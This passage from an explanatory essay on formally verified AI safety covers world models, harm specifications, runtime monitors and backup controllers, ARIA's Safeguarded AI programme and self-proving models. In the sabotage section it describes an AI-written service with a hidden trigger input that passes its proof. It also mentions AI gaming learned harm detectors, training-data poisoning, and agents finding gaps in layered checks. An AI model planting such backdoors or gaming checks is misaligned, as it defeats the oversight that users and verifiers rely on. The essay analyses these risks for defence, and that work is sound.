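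Omohundro would instead have a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, and prove only that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. The proof would involve no biology, but the list is only as good as the board's judgement. A reader of Dickson's post similarly points out that Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and that proving this is much easier than proving that any given sequence is harmless.

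Dickson also describes advocates as promising failure rates of 0 percent. Martinez Suñe answers that the safety specification can itself allow for some probability of harm. Uncertainty about the world model can also enter the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a guarantee over $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

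With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. Someone still has to justify the value of $\varepsilon$. That is especially hard when an AI system chooses its actions by searching for plans, because the search may lead it to exactly the situations where the model is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply, that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow, because an agent can succeed by trial and error, without a model that anyone could write down. The agent also needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover every plan. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

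### Specifying harm

Even a perfect model of the world wouldn't determine which outcomes count as harmful. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people because someone has shown it out of context. It is unclear whether a specification against misinformation should forbid it. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the recipient.

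They suggest several ways round this. A logical formula could contain a neural network that has learned to recognise a concept such as harm, but an AI system could then game the network, as it can game a learned reward. A developer could use several candidate specifications, but they may conflict. A developer could also specify safety for a whole system when she can't specify it for the parts. For example, nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to formalise. The hard part is then the world model, which has to include the camera's mistakes.

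Ammann would specify which states a system must not enter, without trying to formalise human preferences as a whole. She thinks this approach is unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended, but she expects it to work for electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well.

Hatfield-Dodds's sharpest criticism is that advocates refer to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann answers that the benefits of many narrow applications could add up, especially if they protected power grids and other infrastructure from attack. That is a good reason to build them, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for a general-purpose assistant.

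Another commenter asks how anyone could model human psychology soundly. One suggestion in reply is to assume that people are safe as long as an AI system sends them fewer than $N$ bits in total. If each use sends one bit, people would stop after $N$ uses. The proposal is precise, but nobody knows a safe value of $N$.

### Proofs that go stale

Dickson expects guarantees about physical systems to hold only for short periods. He also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. She would need continuous inspections with access to the hardware and the source code, which AI laboratories are unlikely to allow. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything.

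Proponents accept that some guarantees will hold only for a limited time, and they design for this. One option is to approve a system for a fixed period and shut it down unless somebody verifies it again. Another is to pair an advanced controller with a simple backup, such as a program that can only land the drone that the advanced controller flies. Before each step, the verifier checks that the backup could still land the drone safely afterwards. If it can't establish this, the backup takes over at once. The backup's ability to land the drone safely is then an invariant, and each check has to look only a step or two ahead.

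This design depends on the system being able to stop safely, as a drone can by landing. An agent that has sent a secret to a stranger can't undo that by stopping. For such actions, the verifier would have to examine the consequences before the agent acts, however far in the future they are.

Ammann also recommends a *runtime monitor*, which compares what happens with what the world model predicted and switches to the backup when they differ. A monitor is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate and the monitor tests whether it is. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but goes too far in arguing that a real guarantee would make them pointless. However, a monitor may detect an error only after the error has caused damage.

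Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to ensure that the proof matches the machine. Existing tools can do part of this, and she agrees that the hardware also has to be trustworthy.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA hoped to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields behind a gatekeeper, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only this way. ARIA redirected the programme in late 2025 and later narrowed its applications, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

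| Part of the programme | Original plan | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs | Larger, with £18 million moved from machine learning |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop the AI for a general gatekeeper workflow | Cancelled |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for uses such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Mainly cybersecurity, with no second call for physical applications |

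ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. It had planned to offer a safer alternative to general chat access, on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. It now considers that hypothesis false. It also decided that building better tools for all AI systems would achieve more than training specialised systems to use its own tools. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, adds in the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

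In a call that closed on 1 July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical software, and others to attack it. It has since opened a rolling call for more builders, who will work in eight-week cycles while a central team tries to break each system. Applicants must state their threat models and assumptions. This is a sensible way to test proofs because the attackers can look for false assumptions as well as errors in the code.

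ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before anyone had built the general workflow, so the change is not evidence that gatekeepers fail technically, but nobody has demonstrated that they succeed either. The change does count against the original plan to make AI safer with gatekeepers, because a gatekeeper protects nobody from a system that runs without one. The move towards software also fits the critics' view of where proof works best, although ARIA's stated reason is the urgency of cyberattacks. One of Dickson's objections reappears in Ammann's thesis as an open problem: how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to the system in question.

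### Does a proof of correctness exclude sabotage for free?

Security is one area where a proof can cover more than its author thought of. Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, suggested that formal methods could free defenders from having to answer attacks one by one. The essay *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* develops a similar idea with AI in mind. Many attacks trick a program into running code that the attacker supplies, and new tricks appear all the time. The essay argues that a specification can exclude all of them without mentioning any:

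1. Suppose a proof shows that a program always meets its specification, and the specification forbids at least one behaviour that the programming language can express.
2. An attacker who could run arbitrary code inside the program could make it produce that behaviour.
3. The program would then violate its specification, which contradicts the proof, so no such attack exists.

The essay's example is an online service that adds positive numbers. Proving even the weak requirement that every output is positive is enough to show that an attacker can't take control of the program, because an attacker who controlled it could make it return 0.

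The argument is valid for an attack that gives complete control if the formal model covers the attacker's route. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover.

However, sabotage doesn't require complete control. Suppose the AI system that wrote the adding service made it return 1 whenever one of the inputs is 271,828. Every output is still positive, so the proof still holds. The outside attacker in the essay's argument gains enough freedom to cause some behaviour that the specification forbids, but a saboteur who writes the program can choose a behaviour that the specification allows. In the notation used earlier, the proof shows that $\mathcal{B} \subseteq \Phi$, and the sabotaged behaviour is in $\Phi$ but not in $I$.

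A specification that requires the correct sum would expose this particular sabotage. The essay is referring to such specifications when it describes *functional correctness* as, roughly, showing that a program carries out its creator's intentions. But that description assumes that the specification captures those intentions, which is what a proof against gaming would have to establish. A specification that captured them completely would rule out sabotage and all other gaming. If it requires only the correct sum, the service can still send every customer's numbers to a stranger. The essay concedes that trying to define which specifications count as functional correctness can be futile, that earlier specifications overlooked leaks through timing, and that a superintelligent system would need too much latitude to be specified concisely.

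A proof of a narrower claim can still be useful. Suppose a route planner uses a neural network to suggest routes and a verified program that accepts only the shortest. Someone who poisons the network's training data can slow the planner down, but can't make it return a longer route. This protection disappears if the specification relies on the network, for example to decide which roads are safe.

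Verified software can also include unverified code. Symbolic Software, a security firm, says in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) that it published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, which had verified part of its code. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified part, and the two companies still disagree. If CE Labs is right, the proofs held, but a customer who used the vulnerable parts would still have been exposed.

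### Proof as one layer of defence

Some advocates of formal methods avoid the word "guarantee" for this reason. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), a newsletter, dropped its old name, *Progress in GSAI*, partly because "guarantee" doesn't suggest "Swiss cheese". In safety engineering, the Swiss cheese model describes a defence as several layers, each with holes, that works as long as the holes don't line up.

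According to a comment on Ammann's post, proof contributes to such a defence by limiting where errors can remain. If developers prove that each component meets its specification and that the connections between components are correct, the remaining errors are mismatches between the world and the world model, or between the world and the specification. This claim is more modest than a guarantee of safety and easier to defend. It also helps testers decide where to look. In the payments example, they could stop searching the gatekeeper's code for bugs and ask how a false invoice might get approved.

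Like separately written proof checkers, the other layers help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If the same person wrote the specification and reviews the payments, she may overlook the same trick twice. An agent under pressure to get payments through will also tend to find the cases that both layers miss.

### Models that prove each answer

A gatekeeper controls what an AI system does, but users also need to know whether its answers are correct. If a model is 99 percent accurate on average, a user with one question can't tell whether her answer is among the 1 percent that are wrong. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training *self-proving models*, which answer a question and then prove to a separate verification algorithm that the answer is correct.

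They tried this on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute it and prove the result. Such a proof can be very short. To show that $d$ is the greatest common divisor of $a$ and $b$, it is enough to supply two whole numbers $x$ and $y$ such that

$$d > 0, \qquad d \text{ divides } a \text{ and } b, \qquad d = xa + yb.$$

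The greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12, with $x = 1$ and $y = -2$, since $84 - 2 \times 36 = 12$. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 must also divide 12, so none is larger than 12. A model that answered 6 could not supply $x$ and $y$ such that $84x + 36y = 6$, because $84x + 36y$ is always a multiple of 12. Without the condition $d > 0$, a model could answer −12 and pass, so even this specification has to be written with care.

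Other answers call for an *interactive proof*, in which the verification algorithm questions the model. Suppose a model claims that two road networks have different layouts, so that no renaming of the junctions turns one into the other. The verifier picks one of the two at random, shuffles the names of its junctions, and asks which network it started from. If the layouts differ, a sufficiently capable model can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled network contains no clue and the model can only guess, so it would pass 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The verifier has to keep its random choices secret, because a model that could predict them could pass every round even if its claim were false.

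A self-proving model will, with high probability, answer correctly and prove its answer on inputs drawn from a given source. This guarantee is an average over those inputs, so the model may do badly on unusual ones. But on every input, even a highly capable or deceptive model has at most a small chance of getting the verifier to accept a wrong answer. When the model fails, the user is therefore far more likely to receive no accepted answer than a false one. Amit and colleagues give a general training method and prove that it converges under certain assumptions.

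All this requires a definition of a correct answer that an algorithm can check. Many tasks have one, such as factorising a number or finding a timetable without clashes, and *interactive proofs* make it possible to check some answers that have no known short written proof. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) pursues interactive proofs as an approach to AI safety more generally. Nobody has such a definition for "summarise this report fairly". A proof also doesn't help when the definition is wrong. The language model that returned the empty list, for example, attached a valid proof to its answer.

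Even a checkable answer may address only part of the question. If the payments agent reports that the company owes £12,400, it can prove that this is the sum of the unpaid invoices on file, but not that every supplier's invoice is on file.
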